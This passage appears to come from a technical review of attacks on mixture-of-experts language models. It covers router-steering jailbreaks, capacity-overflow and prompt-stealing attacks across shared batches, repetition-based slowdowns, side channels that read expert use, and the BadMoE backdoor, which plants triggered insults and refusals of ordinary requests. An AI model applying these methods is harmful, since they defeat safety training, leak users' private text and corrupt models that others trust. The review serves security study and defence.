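### Misrouter's signed preference

Fei and colleagues doubt that a prompt can reliably keep tokens away from a fixed set of experts, so they score every expert and push the routing in a general direction. Each expert $i$ receives a signed preference:

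$$s_i = \alpha F_i^{\text{request}} - \beta F_i^{\text{answer}} - \gamma F_i^{\text{ordinary}}$$

The three $F$ values measure how often the router selects the expert on plain harmful requests, on harmful requests followed by compliant answers, and on ordinary questions. The Greek letters are positive weights. A positive preference marks an expert to avoid and a negative one an expert to use. The routing loss multiplies each preference by the router's probability for that expert and adds up the results:

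$$L_{\text{route}} = \sum_i s_i \, p_i$$

The formula includes ordinary questions because an attack that avoids generally useful experts may produce only nonsense. When Fei and colleagues masked the tenth of experts used most on ordinary questions, average accuracy on five language and reasoning tests fell from 60.3% to 40.3%. Accuracy on a test of grammatical judgement fell from 53.6% to 10.5%.

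In the four-expert example, suppose experts 1 and 2 have a preference of +1, and experts 3 and 4 a preference of −1. With the original scores, the loss is 0.39. Raising the third score to 1.49 lowers the loss to 0.36, though the router still selects experts 1 and 2. Raising that score to 1.6 lowers the loss to 0.32, and expert 3 replaces expert 2. A lower loss can therefore mean that different experts ran, or only that the router came closer to selecting them.

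Misrouter's search first minimises the routing loss alone. It then adds GCG's objective, the probability of a chosen compliant opening, and keeps the routing loss so that the prompt doesn't revert to its old routing. Fei and colleagues reason that once the selection of experts is settled, an MoE model behaves like a fixed smaller network, which GCG can attack as usual.

### White-box results

Xu and colleagues tested RouteHijack on seven open models with the 313 requests in StrongREJECT. For each model, they optimised one string and attached it to every request.

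| Model | No attack | GCG | RouteHijack | RouteHijack without the refusal-word term | Change in routing to refusal-associated experts, full attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 70.6% | 30.3% | −65.7% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 3.2% | 6.2% | 34.7% | 17.6% | −7.3% |
| Mixtral | 14.6% | 32.3% | 75.1% | 29.6% | −30.7% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 4.2% | 21.1% | 87.2% | 47.8% | −31.3% |
| DeepSeek-MoE | 19.8% | 78.6% | 89.1% | 40.9% | −30.5% |
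| Hunyuan-A13B | 2.6% | 8.0% | 72.2% | 17.8% | +4.6% |
| Pangu-Pro-MoE | 5.2% | 7.4% | 55.9% | 19.6% | −40.4% |
| Average | 7.1% | 21.9% | 69.3% | 29.1% | −28.8% |

The last column gives the change at the final prompt token. A single reusable string achieved an average ASR of 69.3%, which is a strong result. The average rose to 80.7% with a separate string for each request, on a sample of 40 requests per model. The reusable string did little harm to ordinary work, lowering average accuracy from 73.2% to 71.9% when attached to questions from five standard tests. But those tests call for short answers, so they don't show how good the long harmful answers were. Xu and colleagues used two safety classifiers and human reviewers to decide whether an answer broke the rules but, unlike Zhang and colleagues, did not grade answers for usefulness.

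RouteHijack also beat attacks that have far more control over the model because they set its routing directly. In the same tests, the expert masking from *SAFEX* averaged 33.3% and SteerMoE 17.0%. This counts against the idea that routing is the decisive factor, since setting the routing directly should work at least as well as influencing it through text. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to the damage that forced routing does to the answers. The rival methods also used different lists of experts, so masking RouteHijack's own list would have been a fairer comparison.

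The lead over GCG depends heavily on how one runs GCG. On Qwen1.5-MoE with StrongREJECT requests, GCG's success rate was 21.1% in the tests of Xu and colleagues and 63.3% in those of Fei and colleagues. On Phi-3.5-MoE the rates were 6.2% and 46.7%, but on Mixtral Xu and colleagues got the higher rate, 32.3% against 10.0%. Xu and colleagues optimised one string for many requests, whereas Misrouter's procedure optimises a string for each request, and Fei and colleagues probably ran GCG in the same way. That might explain their higher rates on Qwen1.5-MoE and Phi-3.5-MoE, but not their lower rate on Mixtral. In the RouteHijack tests, GCG's success rate was also still rising when the search ended.

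Fei and colleagues compared Misrouter with GCG and with three kinds of hand-written jailbreak. FFA asks the model for a deliberately false but realistic answer, Jailbroken exploits conflicts between the aims of safety training, and WildPrompt uses prompts collected from online communities. The table gives the ASR on AdvBench, with the routing loss in brackets. Losses are comparable only within a column.

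| Attack | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3 | Phi-3.5-MoE | Mixtral | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-MoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 0% (18.48) | 0% (12.03) | 44% (8.88) | 18% (9.59) | 76% (3.91) | 48% (4.78) |
| FFA | 0% (18.45) | 0% (12.00) | 0% (9.18) | 66% (8.53) | 52% (3.70) | 98% (4.34) |
| Jailbroken | 0% (18.51) | 0% (9.45) | 32% (8.28) | 78% (8.00) | 40% (3.47) | 20% (3.71) |
| WildPrompt | 2% (18.45) | 2% (10.31) | 10% (8.73) | 72% (8.06) | 64% (3.47) | 74% (3.80) |
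| Misrouter | 24% (18.34) | 2% (11.98) | 52% (8.55) | 22% (9.19) | 96% (3.78) | 62% (4.53) |
| Misrouter with FFA | 10% (18.33) | 14% (10.69) | 72% (8.88) | 82% (8.39) | 80% (3.58) | 100% (4.22) |

Misrouter had a higher success rate than GCG on all six models, averaging 43% against 31%. On gpt-oss-20b, it reached 24%, while the best of the other methods reached 2%. However, 24% is 12 successes in 50 requests, which is compatible with a true rate from about 14% to 37%. On StrongREJECT, Misrouter reached 11.7% on the same model and the best other method 3.3%, or about seven successes against two.

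Misrouter alone does not consistently outperform existing attacks, although Fei and colleagues write that both it and its combination with FFA do. On Mixtral, all three hand-written methods succeeded at least three times as often as Misrouter, and on DeepSeek-MoE two of the three did better. The combination has the highest average success rate, 60%, but on gpt-oss-20b adding FFA cut Misrouter's success rate from 24% to 10%.

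### Removing one part at a time

The full RouteHijack attack combines two routing terms with a refusal-word term that acts on the output, so its average attack success rate (ASR) of 69.3% does not measure the effect of steering the router alone. When Xu and colleagues removed the refusal-word term, the search used only router probabilities and average ASR fell to 29.1%. That is still four times the rate with no attack, but only seven points above plain GCG. On Mixtral and DeepSeek-MoE, the routing-only search did worse than GCG, and on DeepSeek-MoE it reached barely half of GCG's rate.

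Removing suppression lowered the average ASR to 7.1%, the same as with no attack. This drop reflects broken output rather than a return to refusing. On six of the seven models, more than half of the outputs were disordered or unrelated to the request, and three models scored 0%. On Mixtral, the only model whose output was mostly coherent and relevant, ASR without suppression was 32.8%, slightly higher than without the refusal-word term.

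Xu and colleagues suggest that the collapse happened because the search raised the probabilities of a few compliance-associated experts so far that they crowded out the experts needed for grammar. This fits poorly with their design, because the promotion term stops rewarding increases once the total probability reaches the bound. The search may instead have reached the bound early, leaving only the refusal-word term to improve. Gibberish fully satisfies that term because it contains no refusal words. If this is what happened, the suppression term may have helped partly by keeping the search away from strings that make the model produce gibberish.

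A run with only the refusal-word term would help to decide between these explanations, but Xu and colleagues don't report one. They removed one term at a time, leaving the other two in place. Without promotion, the average was 50.2%, so suppression and the refusal-word term together account for most of the attack's success. These figures don't show how much each of the two contributes.

Two other comparisons provide the best evidence in the RouteHijack study that steering contributes something. Xu and colleagues repeated the whole attack with experts chosen by comparing prompts instead of answers, and average ASR was 30.5%, against 69.3% with the usual list. When they targeted half as many experts, the average dropped to 17.0%. Both tests kept the refusal-word term, so if that term alone accounted for most of the attack's success, the list of experts should have mattered much less. However,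 a poorly chosen list might also hold the search back by directing it towards useless strings.

The drop to 17.0% is hard to reconcile with the same study's claim that safety behaviour is concentrated in a small subset of experts. Xu and colleagues found that most experts in DeepSeek-MoE were about equally active in refusals and compliant answers, while a minority were clearly more active in one than the other. Yet the attack worked well only when it targeted far more experts than the dozen that Lai and colleagues masked in Qwen3. *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* (2026) also found no tiny fixed set of responsible experts. Routing in Mixtral was spread over much of the model's 256 experts and differed only modestly between harmful and harmless prompts, though the study used just ten prompts of each kind and could have missed a good deal.

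The experts on a long list can still affect a model's safety. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) repaired an unsafe version of OLMoE, then restored the pre-repair parameters of a selected 10–15% of the experts in each layer. The model's harmlessness score fell from 1.00 to 0.31, compared with 0.92 when the same number of random experts were restored. However, the experiment changed what the experts compute, and the router could have kept choosing them as before.

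Fei and colleagues took Misrouter apart more thoroughly, but on only one model, Qwen1.5-MoE.

| Search objective | ASR on AdvBench | Routing loss on AdvBench | ASR on StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output only (GCG) | 76.0% | 3.91 | 63.3% |
| Routing only | 36.0% | 3.52 | 21.7% |
| Both from the start | 88.0% | 3.91 | 73.3% |
| Routing, then output | 88.0% | 3.87 | 75.0% |
| Routing, then both (Misrouter) | 96.0% | 3.78 | 80.0% |

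Optimising the routing alone gave the lowest routing loss but also the lowest ASR. It still beat plain requests, which succeeded 0% of the time on AdvBench and 5% on StrongREJECT. But an attacker who ignores routing can achieve most of Misrouter's success on this model.

The routing term adds 20 points on AdvBench, or ten requests, and about 17 on StrongREJECT. Fei and colleagues credit the two phases and say that optimising both objectives from the start performs poorly, but that version reached 88% on AdvBench, 12 points above GCG. Its routing loss was 3.91, the same as GCG's, so 12 of the 20 extra points appeared without any visible improvement in routing. Perhaps the routing changed at a few important tokens and the change didn't show up in the average. Or the extra term may merely have led the search to different strings that worked for other reasons. A control with randomly assigned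 preferences would test this, but the study doesn't include one.

Fei and colleagues provided more direct evidence by masking experts in Qwen1.5-MoE according to the signed preference and sending plain harmful requests, with no adversarial prompt. Choosing experts by activity on harmful requests alone gave the ASR of 14% on AdvBench mentioned earlier. Sparing experts that are useful on ordinary questions raised it to 26%, and also sparing those active in compliant answers raised it to 62%, while refusals fell from 92% to 12%. The text of the requests never changed, so the change of experts must have caused the effect. Complete control of routing can therefore make one model give harmful answers, but a prompt gives much less control, as the 36% from routing-only search suggests. Without a comparison against masking random experts, some of the 62% could also reflect general disruption, though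 the steep rise between the three lists makes that unlikely to be the main cause.

### Routing measurements and their limits

Xu and colleagues also measured how routing changed under attack. At the last prompt token, the probability of refusal-associated experts fell by 28.75% on average, and that of compliance-associated experts rose by 28.51%. Over the whole generated answer, the router selected refusal-associated experts 23.44% less often and compliance-associated experts 22.87% more often. They take this as confirmation that the attack manipulates the router and doesn't merely distract the model.

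The figures for the whole answer can't support that conclusion. Xu and colleagues defined refusal-associated experts as the experts the router selects more often in refusals than in compliant answers, so a model that switches from refusing to complying will tend to use them less, whatever caused the switch. A successful hand-written role-play prompt should produce the same pattern.

The measurement at the last prompt token avoids this circularity because the model has not yet written anything. It shows that the search met its objective on most models, but not that the change in routing produced the answers. A fall in probability may not change which experts are selected, because an expert well above the cut-off can lose a third of its probability and still run, with a smaller weight.

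Across the seven models, larger shifts hardly go with higher success rates, though one would expect them to if the shift drove success. Phi-3.5-MoE fits that expectation, with a small shift and the lowest success rate. But Pangu-Pro-MoE had a larger shift than DeepSeek-MoE and a success rate 33 points lower, and Qwen3 had more than twice Mixtral's shift and a slightly lower success rate. The test is weak because there are only seven models and their safety training differs, so the lack of a pattern rules out little.

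Hunyuan-A13B is a clearer exception. At the measured token, routing to its refusal-associated experts *rose* by 4.64%, more than the 2.58% rise for its compliance-associated experts, yet the attack succeeded on 72.2% of requests. Xu and colleagues suggest that the refusal-word term prevented an immediate refusal, the model wrote a compliant opening, and the routing shifted afterwards. This account is reasonable, but it implies that the model begins to comply before the routing shifts. The ablation is consistent with it, since Hunyuan lost 54 points without the refusal-word term, more than any other model.

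Misrouter's own measurements raise a similar difficulty. On gpt-oss-20b, where the attack's advantage was most striking, its routing loss was 18.34, compared with 18.48 for GCG and 18.46 for a plain request. Fei and colleagues treat lower losses than GCG's as confirmation that the gains come from steering, but the difference here is less than 1%. The loss appears to be a total over many layers, so it might hide a large change in a layer that matters, but they don't report it by layer. Without that breakdown, the loss gives little reason to attribute the 12 successes to routing.

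Prompts with lower losses were often no more successful. On Qwen3, the Jailbroken prompts had a loss of 9.45, against 11.98 for Misrouter, but never succeeded. On Qwen1.5-MoE, they had a loss of 3.47 and an attack success rate (ASR) of 40%, against 3.78 and 96% for Misrouter. Fei and colleagues argue that such prompts reach a favourable routing pattern but lack an output objective to exploit it. They may be right, in which case favourable routing is not enough by itself. On Mixtral, however, every hand-written method had both a lower loss and a much higher ASR than Misrouter.

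The low losses may simply reflect how Fei and colleagues built the signed preference. Their examples of harmful compliance included paraphrases, perturbed wording and reframed requests, all common jailbreak techniques. Experts that handle jailbreak-like text would therefore have received favourable scores, and any hand-written jailbreak would tend to activate them. The preference also gives higher scores to experts that are often active on ordinary questions, which probably favours fluent prose over the odd strings that GCG produces. The routing loss may partly measure what kind of text a prompt is.

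The same change in a token's vector can affect both refusal and routing. Marbut and colleagues weakened refusals by subtracting a single direction from these vectors, without selecting any experts. If an adversarial string similarly reduces the component of $x$ along the refusal direction $d$ by $c$, each expert's score changes by $-c\,(w_i \cdot d)$. Experts whose router rows $w_i$ point along $d$ lose probability, and profiling would tend to label these experts refusal-associated. The routing would shift as the attacker intends and the model would comply, but the shift might have contributed nothing to that compliance.

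A researcher could separate the two by running a successful adversarial prompt while restoring the router scores that the plain request produced at the last prompt token. If the refusals returned, the attack would depend on the routing shift at that token. If the model still complied, the adversarial prompt would be acting through attention, the experts' inputs, or routing later in the answer. Neither study reports this experiment.

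## Attacks through shared batches and hardware

The attacks on refusal change how a model answers the attacker's own requests, while other routing attacks harm people who share a batch or a processor with the attacker. Researchers have used these to alter another user's answer, recover another user's prompt and make everyone wait longer. They did almost all of this work on their own machines.

### Expert capacity

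A cap on the tokens each expert may receive from one batch lets a server reserve memory and computing time in advance. Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024), in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, give the usual formula, which rounds the result to a whole number:

$$\text{slots per expert} = \frac{\text{tokens in the batch} \times k \times C}{N}$$

As before, $k$ is the number of experts per token and $N$ is the number of experts. The developer sets the capacity factor $C$. At $C = 1$, there are just enough slots if the tokens spread evenly. A larger factor leaves room for uneven routing but wastes resources on empty slots.

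In a batch of 16 tokens with four experts, top-1 routing and a capacity factor of 1, each expert has 16 × 1 × 1 ÷ 4 = 4 slots. If an attacker's tokens come first and four of them go to expert 2, no slot is left for a victim's token that comes later in the batch and also scores highest for expert 2. Some systems then drop the token, so the layer passes its vector on unchanged. Others reroute it to an expert with a free slot. In both cases, the token reaches the next layer with a different vector from the one it would have had in a batch where expert 2 had a free slot. Dense models don't have this problem, because they process the requests in a batch independently.

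With a capacity factor of 4, each expert in the example has 16 slots and can't overflow. A factor of $N/k$ always prevents overflow, because no token takes more than one slot in any expert.

### Changing another user's answer

Hayes, Shumailov and Yona tested this weakness on Mixtral with a common rule for allocating expert slots. The router goes through the batch in order and assigns each token to its highest-scoring expert, then goes through it again to assign each token to its second-highest-scoring expert. Experts are therefore most likely to be full when the router reaches requests near the end of the batch.

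Mixtral's default code has no capacity limit, so Hayes and colleagues had to add one. Their batch held eight prompts of 12 tokens each, and every expert could take 38 of the 96 tokens, a capacity factor of about 1.6. They acknowledged that such a low limit would almost certainly harm longer answers. The victim's prompt asked for the sum of one and one. The attacker wrote the other seven prompts and always placed the victim's last. The attacker didn't need the model's parameters, but used its next-token probabilities to guide a random search for better prompts.

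Before the attack, the model gave "2" a probability of 25.9% and "1" about 20%. One expert was already exactly full, with 37 of the attacker's tokens and one of the victim's. After 60 rounds of search, another attacker token had taken the last slot, and "1" became the most likely answer. The starting point was very favourable, because the attack had only a narrow lead to overturn and a single slot to fill. When Hayes and colleagues put other sums in the same batch, the model got four plus four wrong but still got two plus two right.

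The attack failed at capacity factors of 2 and above, and when the victim's prompt came first in the batch. Coming first does not fully protect the victim under top-2 routing, because the router assigns every token's first-choice expert before any token's second choice. In a separate test with white-box access and only 20 slots per expert, the search pushed all six of a victim's tokens out of a chosen expert within 28 rounds.

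Removing the capacity limit or raising the capacity factor to $N/k$ eliminates this weakness. Hayes and colleagues also suggested shuffling the order of requests, using a larger capacity factor, and sampling experts in proportion to their router probabilities. Their attack failed against each of these measures, but they tested only a weak search on one prompt and did not claim that the measures guarantee protection.

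### Reading another user's prompt

*Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) shows how to use the same dependence between requests to recover text. The attack needs expert-choice routing, in which the router chooses tokens for each expert rather than experts for each token. For each expert, it ranks all the tokens in the batch and keeps a fixed number with the highest scores. This gives every expert the same load, but it also means that whether a token gets a slot depends on the scores of other users' tokens.

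The attack recovers the prompt one token at a time:

1. The attacker takes the part of the prompt already recovered, which is empty at first, and adds a guess for the next token. This text is the probe.
2. Other text in the batch fills a chosen expert until only one slot is left for either the guess or the victim's real token.
3. The attacker runs the batch twice, once with the probe before the victim's prompt and once with it after.
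4. If the guess is wrong, the two tokens normally have different scores, and the higher-scoring one gets the slot in both runs. If the guess is right, the two tokens have identical vectors and tie, so the slot goes to whichever comes first.

If the guess is correct, changing the order therefore changes the model's output for the attacker's own probe. The attacker never sees the victim's answer. An attacker who already has a guess for the entire prompt can check it with two queries, because the last token's vector depends on everything before it.

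Yona and colleagues recovered 996 of 1,000 secret messages in full, but each message was a common English word spelled out in single characters, and the attacker had only 27 options for each character. They used the first two layers of Mixtral, replaced the router with an expert-choice one, and rounded values inside the model to five digits so that exact ties would occur. The attacker had a local copy of the model, controlled the order of the batch, and could put the victim's prompt into one batch after another.

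The attack took about 100 queries to the target per recovered character. In theory, the number of queries grows in proportion to the number of possible tokens and to the square of the prompt's length. Mixtral's full vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, which would multiply the number of queries per token by nearly 1,200 if the attacker guessed blindly. Yona and colleagues suggest that a language model could propose likely tokens instead.

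The computation required on the local copy is a worse obstacle. To tell from the output whether the probe got the slot, the attacker compares that output with the local copy's outputs for different combinations of experts. There are $2^{DN}$ combinations for $D$ layers with $N$ experts each, which is 65,536 for two layers of eight experts and $2^{256}$ for all 32 layers of Mixtral. Checking only combinations close to an initial estimate reduced the work in the experiment, but Yona and colleagues still call the attack infeasible against real systems.

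A service can prevent this attack by keeping different users' requests from affecting each other's routing. Randomness in the batch order, the capacity or the routing would also disrupt it, because it relies on filling an expert to exactly the right point. The main open models in the earlier sections select experts separately for each token, so they don't meet the attack's first condition.

### Why the busiest processor sets the pace

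Without a capacity limit, a popular expert processes all the tokens it receives, which delays other users' responses instead of making them less accurate. The delay is greatest when a service spreads a model over several graphics processing units (GPUs), the processors that run most large models. Under expert parallelism, each GPU holds some of the experts and processes the tokens that go to them. The GPUs have to combine their results before the next layer can start, so those that finish early wait for the slowest.

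If each of the four experts in the earlier example has its own GPU, an even spread gives every GPU four tokens. If all 16 tokens go to expert 2, its GPU has four times the work and the other three sit idle. The total computation is the same, but the expert part of the layer takes up to four times as long. With the capacity limit of four, the layer would finish on time but drop or reroute 12 tokens. A service can limit delays by capping its experts, but the cap lets one user's tokens affect another user's answer.

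Uneven loads also occur without an attacker. *MoEless* (2026) describes highly skewed use of experts in ordinary serving, in part because the mix of requests keeps changing. The GPUs with popular experts also have more data to send and receive, which adds to the delay.

### Slowing a service with repetitive prompts

*RepetitionCurse* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) made the load as uneven as possible with prompts that repeat the same token. Copies of a token start with the same vector and remain similar in later layers, because attention mixes much the same information into each copy. The router therefore sends nearly all of them to the same $k$ experts. Training penalises uneven use of experts on ordinary text, but nothing enforces balance on unusual text once the model is in service. The attacker needs no gradients, surrogate model or knowledge of the router. In tests on Mixtral and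 Qwen3, the routing stayed concentrated for prompts of 100 to 16,384 tokens and under five system prompts.

The worst possible imbalance depends on how many experts share a GPU. With $G$ GPUs and $m$ experts on each, Huang and colleagues compare the heaviest possible load on one GPU with an even share:

$$\text{maximum imbalance} = \frac{\min(k, m)}{k / G}$$

Mixtral selects two of eight experts. On eight GPUs, each GPU holds one expert and can receive at most one of a token's two selections, so the maximum is 1 ÷ (2/8) = 4. Qwen3-30B-A3B selects eight of 128 experts, and its maximum on eight GPUs is 8. Reaching 8 would require all eight selected experts to be on one GPU, and the attacker can control neither which experts the router selects nor where the service puts them.

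Huang and colleagues ran 13 open models on their own GPUs with vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models. They measured the time to first token, which is the user's wait before the answer begins. Each batch contained 16,384 tokens, and repetitive prompts replaced none, half or all of a set of real user requests. The table shows how much the time to first token increased for six of the models, compared with batches with no attack.

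| Model | Experts selected | 8 GPUs, half of requests are attacks | 8 GPUs, all attacks | 32 GPUs, all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2 of 8 | 61% | 148% | Not possible |
| Llama 4 Scout (Meta) | 1 of 16 | 50% | 91% | Not tested |
| Kimi-Linear, base version (Moonshot AI) | 8 of 256 | 12% | 29% | 67% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 12% | 22% | 115% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4 of 32 | 8% | 20% | Not tested |
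| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6 of 64 | 10% | 20% | Not tested |

Across all 13 models, the increase on eight GPUs was 20% to 148%, the range that Huang and colleagues give in their abstract. This range comes from batches made up entirely of attack requests, which delay other users only by making them wait in the queue. When half the requests in a batch came from ordinary users, those users waited 7% to 65% longer. To sustain that delay, an attacker would have to keep supplying half of a service's traffic. The comparison holds the amount of text constant, so the extra delay comes on top of what the same volume of ordinary requests would cause.

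More GPUs made the attack more effective. On Qwen3, the increase with attack-only batches grew from 14% on two GPUs to 22% on eight and 115% on 32. This matters for large services because, according to Huang and colleagues, DeepSeek processes prompts for DeepSeek-V3 on groups of 32 GPUs.

Huang and colleagues also estimated the effect on service guarantees. They assumed that a provider promises a first token within a set time and succeeds for 99% of requests. They calculated that the attack could lower this to 86.4% on Mixtral, using a statistical model of waiting times in which *every* request takes 2.48 times as long, the slowdown they measured in attack-only batches. With the 1.61 measured in half-and-half batches, the same formula gives about 95%.

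### The test on commercial services

Huang and colleagues also sent 100 repetitive and 100 ordinary prompts to each of eight open models on commercial APIs. All the prompts were 20,000 tokens long, and the researchers spaced them out to avoid disrupting the services. On average, the first token took 1.9 to 7.1 times as long to arrive for the repetitive prompts, depending on the model. The lower bounds of the 95% confidence intervals ranged from 1.5 to 4.7.

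These measurements cover only the researchers' own requests. Repetitive prompts likely use more of the services' computing time, but the measurements don't show that any other customer waited longer. It also isn't certain that routing caused the delay. On hosted gpt-oss-20b, repetitive prompts took 3.7 times as long, whereas the largest increase in the local tests of that model was 20%. The provider may have used more GPUs or placed the experts differently, or it may handle very repetitive text slowly for a reason unrelated to routing. Sending the same prompts to dense models on the same services would have helped distinguish these explanations.

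Even so, this is the closest any of these studies came to attacking a production service. Hayes et al. and Yona et al. ran their attacks only on modified local models.

### What would stop the slowdown

The conditions for RepetitionCurse are common in current software. vLLM and SGLang, another popular serving program, both support expert parallelism and put experts on GPUs in numerical order unless the operator turns on load balancing. The slowdowns in the local tests also suggest that vLLM processes all of a busy expert's tokens instead of dropping some. This would protect its users from the attack on Mixtral's answers but leave them exposed to delays.

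Rebalancing software can move experts between GPUs as traffic changes, but Huang and colleagues put the typical interval at around ten minutes, and an attack can do damage between moves. They tested one arrangement of experts based on ordinary traffic and another based on traffic that included the attack. Including the attack traffic helped only a little. On Qwen3 with 32 GPUs, their score for the load on the busiest GPU fell from 0.38 to 0.33.

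In Qwen3's middle layers, repetitive prompts tend to go to the same few experts whichever token they repeat. Huang and colleagues therefore tried a better arrangement, which placed these experts on different GPUs and lowered the score to 0.25. No arrangement made any difference for Llama 4 Scout, because each token goes to a single routed expert and the repeated tokens all go to the same one.

Huang and colleagues recommend that providers limit how widely they spread experts across devices until better balancing exists. Doing so would give up some of the efficiency that led providers to adopt expert parallelism.

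They reject another defence, filtering out prompts that are unusually easy for a small language model to predict, arguing that it would also block computer code and slow every request. Their figures only weakly support the first objection. At 8,192 tokens, code had a perplexity of 3.8 and the attack prompts had a perplexity of 1.2, a wide enough gap to separate typical examples. Counting distinct tokens would catch exact repetition without a second model, although an attacker could respond by varying the text.

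### Reading expert use from the hardware

The experts that run can also reveal what a user wrote. For each token, the router in gpt-oss-20b selects four of 32 experts in each of 24 layers. Each layer has 35,960 possible selections, or about 15 bits of information, which adds up to 363 bits over all the layers. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, estimated from actual use that the selections carry at most 206 bits. Picking one token from the model's vocabulary of 201,088 takes fewer than 18 bits. Much of the information in the selections repeats from layer to layer or reflects context, but there is still more than enough to identify the token.

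Nuriyev and Kulp trained a decoder to recover text from expert selections, using 100 million tokens of web text and the experts selected for each token. On new passages of 32 tokens, it recovered 91.2% of the tokens from the selections alone. A simpler decoder that treated each token separately recovered 63.1%. Both decoders had error-free records of the selections in every layer, and the result doesn't show how an attacker would get such records. Nuriyev and Kulp also didn't test partial records or a decoder trained on one model and used on another.

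One way to attack is through a side channel, a physical by-product of computation, such as timing or memory use, that depends on the data. In *MoEcho*, Ding, Xu and colleagues (2025) built four side channels, and the table lists what each requires.

| Hardware and signal | Access | Information | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU: use of its fast memory (cache) | A program on the victim's processor core and a shared copy of the model library | Number of prompt tokens each expert processes | Correlation of 0.90 with the true numbers |
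| CPU: time to reload parts of experts | The same | Experts used for each token of the answer | 99.2% |
| GPU: performance counters | Permission to read the counters and a shared model library | Number of prompt tokens each expert processes | Correlation of 0.99 |
| GPU: time to access experts' memory | The same | Experts used for each token of the answer | 94.3% |

The attacker must also run the model beforehand on known text to learn which patterns of expert use go with which words. These requirements rule out an ordinary API customer, but not malware on a user's computer or another tenant on a rented server.

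Ding and colleagues identified a patient's illness from 116 possibilities with 99.8% accuracy on DeepSeek-V2-Lite when the prompts were short medical forms in a known format. When patients described their condition in free text of similar length, accuracy fell to 56.5%, even with a perfect record of which experts the model used, compared with 0.9% expected from guessing. They also recovered 92.8% of the tokens in the model's answers.

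All the experiments ran on one laboratory machine, and other activity made two of the channels less accurate. With three other workloads running, the share of experts identified for each answer token fell from 99.2% to 81.4% on the CPU and from 94.3% to 68.3% on the GPU. Ding and colleagues expected the other two channels to withstand such interference. They did not examine a server that mixes several users' tokens in one batch, where the number of tokens per expert would depend on more than one prompt.

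The software also matters, because the attacks assume that experts run one after another, as in the code that Ding and colleagues studied. According to Huang and colleagues, modern serving programs process all the experts on a GPU together. This should weaken at least the signals that depend on timing each expert separately, though nobody in these studies measured by how much. Spreading experts over several GPUs doesn't necessarily help. Nuriyev and Kulp point out that if every expert has its own device, an attacker who can see which devices are active also learns which experts ran.

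*PolicySniff* (2026) describes a later attack on a shared GPU. It also relies on experts running separately, but it requires less access because it doesn't read performance counters. It reveals only an authorisation setting in a cached part of the prompt, not the user's text.

*SparSEEty* (Jo, Park and colleagues, 2026) showed that encrypting a virtual machine's memory isn't enough to prevent such leaks in a related design, software that saves work by skipping inactive neurons. The software ran in a confidential virtual machine, which is meant to protect data even from whoever operates the server, but an attacker in control of the server could still see which parts of memory the software used. By monitoring only 100 neurons in the first layer, Jo and colleagues reconstructed prompts and answers almost exactly. MoE models also read different parts of memory for different inputs, so the same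 kind of attack may work on them, but this experiment didn't test that.

Operators can make the known side channels harder to use by restricting performance counters and precise timers, and by not letting strangers share a processor. Ding and colleagues suggest running experts in random order. Nuriyev and Kulp say services should protect logs of expert selections as carefully as the text itself. Adding errors to the selections reduced their decoder's accuracy but did not defeat it.

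The most thorough protection is to give every expert the same amount of work whatever the input, using dummy tokens where necessary. *CipherGenome* (2026) tests this kind of padding on an MoE model that processes DNA sequences. Using only the number of tokens per expert, a classifier identified which of 16 groups of organisms a sequence came from with 54.9% accuracy, against 6.25% for guessing. Padding all the experts in a layer to the level of the busiest one cut this to 8.9% and required 1.38 times as many slots. Removing the leak completely took 2.71 times the resources of running without padding. The overhead could be quite different for a language model, but full padding gives up much of the efficiency that makes MoE models attractive.

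## Backdoors and fine-tuning that change the routing

An attacker who can train a model can build the behaviour they want into its parameters and wait for others to use the model, without having to search for a jailbreak or share a processor with anyone. If they plant a backdoor, ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal it, because only they know the trigger. Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals on every request, sometimes unintentionally.

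### BadMoE

Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *BadMoE*, consider an attacker who downloads an open MoE model, plants a backdoor and publishes the result as an improved version. Once other people are running the model, the attacker has no control over it beyond the text it receives. The attack has three steps:

1. The attacker runs the original model on ordinary examples of a task, such as classifying film reviews, and picks two experts in one layer that the router seldom selects.
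2. A gradient-guided search like GCG's looks for a short trigger that the router will send to those experts. The final choice also favours triggers that read fairly naturally.
3. The attacker fine-tunes the two experts, along with small additions to the attention layers, on data in which 1% of the examples contain the trigger and the answer the attacker wants.

The router's parameters do not change. The experts must be rarely active on the chosen task but can be active often on others. In one test on OLMoE, the two experts were seldom active on general instructions but were the most active when the model summarised dialogues. The backdoor still worked on 499 of 500 instructions containing the trigger, and the summaries did not get worse.

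For a backdoor, the ASR is the share of inputs with the trigger that produce the attacker's chosen output. The table gives averages over three training runs.

| Planted behaviour | Mixtral | OLMoE | DeepSeek-MoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong sentiment, short film reviews | 99.8% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| Wrong sentiment, long film reviews | 98.3% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Wrong topic, news stories | 99.6% | 100.0% | 99.2% |
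| Wrong emotion, tweets | 61.6% | 76.3% | 92.6% |
| Insult in the answer | 97.8% | 100.0% | 98.8% |
| Refusal of an ordinary request | 99.7% | 99.3% | 99.7% |

Without the trigger, classification accuracy was at most 0.7 points below that of a model fine-tuned on the same data without the poisoned examples. On 2,464 varied inputs without the trigger, the planted insult appeared once in DeepSeek-MoE and never in the other two models. The planted behaviours were all fixed labels or phrases, so the results don't show that an attacker could plant something more flexible, such as subtly biased advice.

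### How much the routing contributes

Conventional backdoors do about as well. When Wang and colleagues used a fixed trigger phrase and trained all the experts instead of two, the insult appeared in 98.0% of Mixtral's answers and 100% of OLMoE's. The optimised trigger did better against ONION, a filter that deletes words that make a text less predictable. ONION cut the fixed trigger's success rate by about 60 percentage points on both models, but the optimised trigger's by only one point on Mixtral and 18.5 on OLMoE. However, Wang and colleagues had also selected the optimised trigger for fluency, which ONION tests, so its effect on routing may have had little to do with this advantage.

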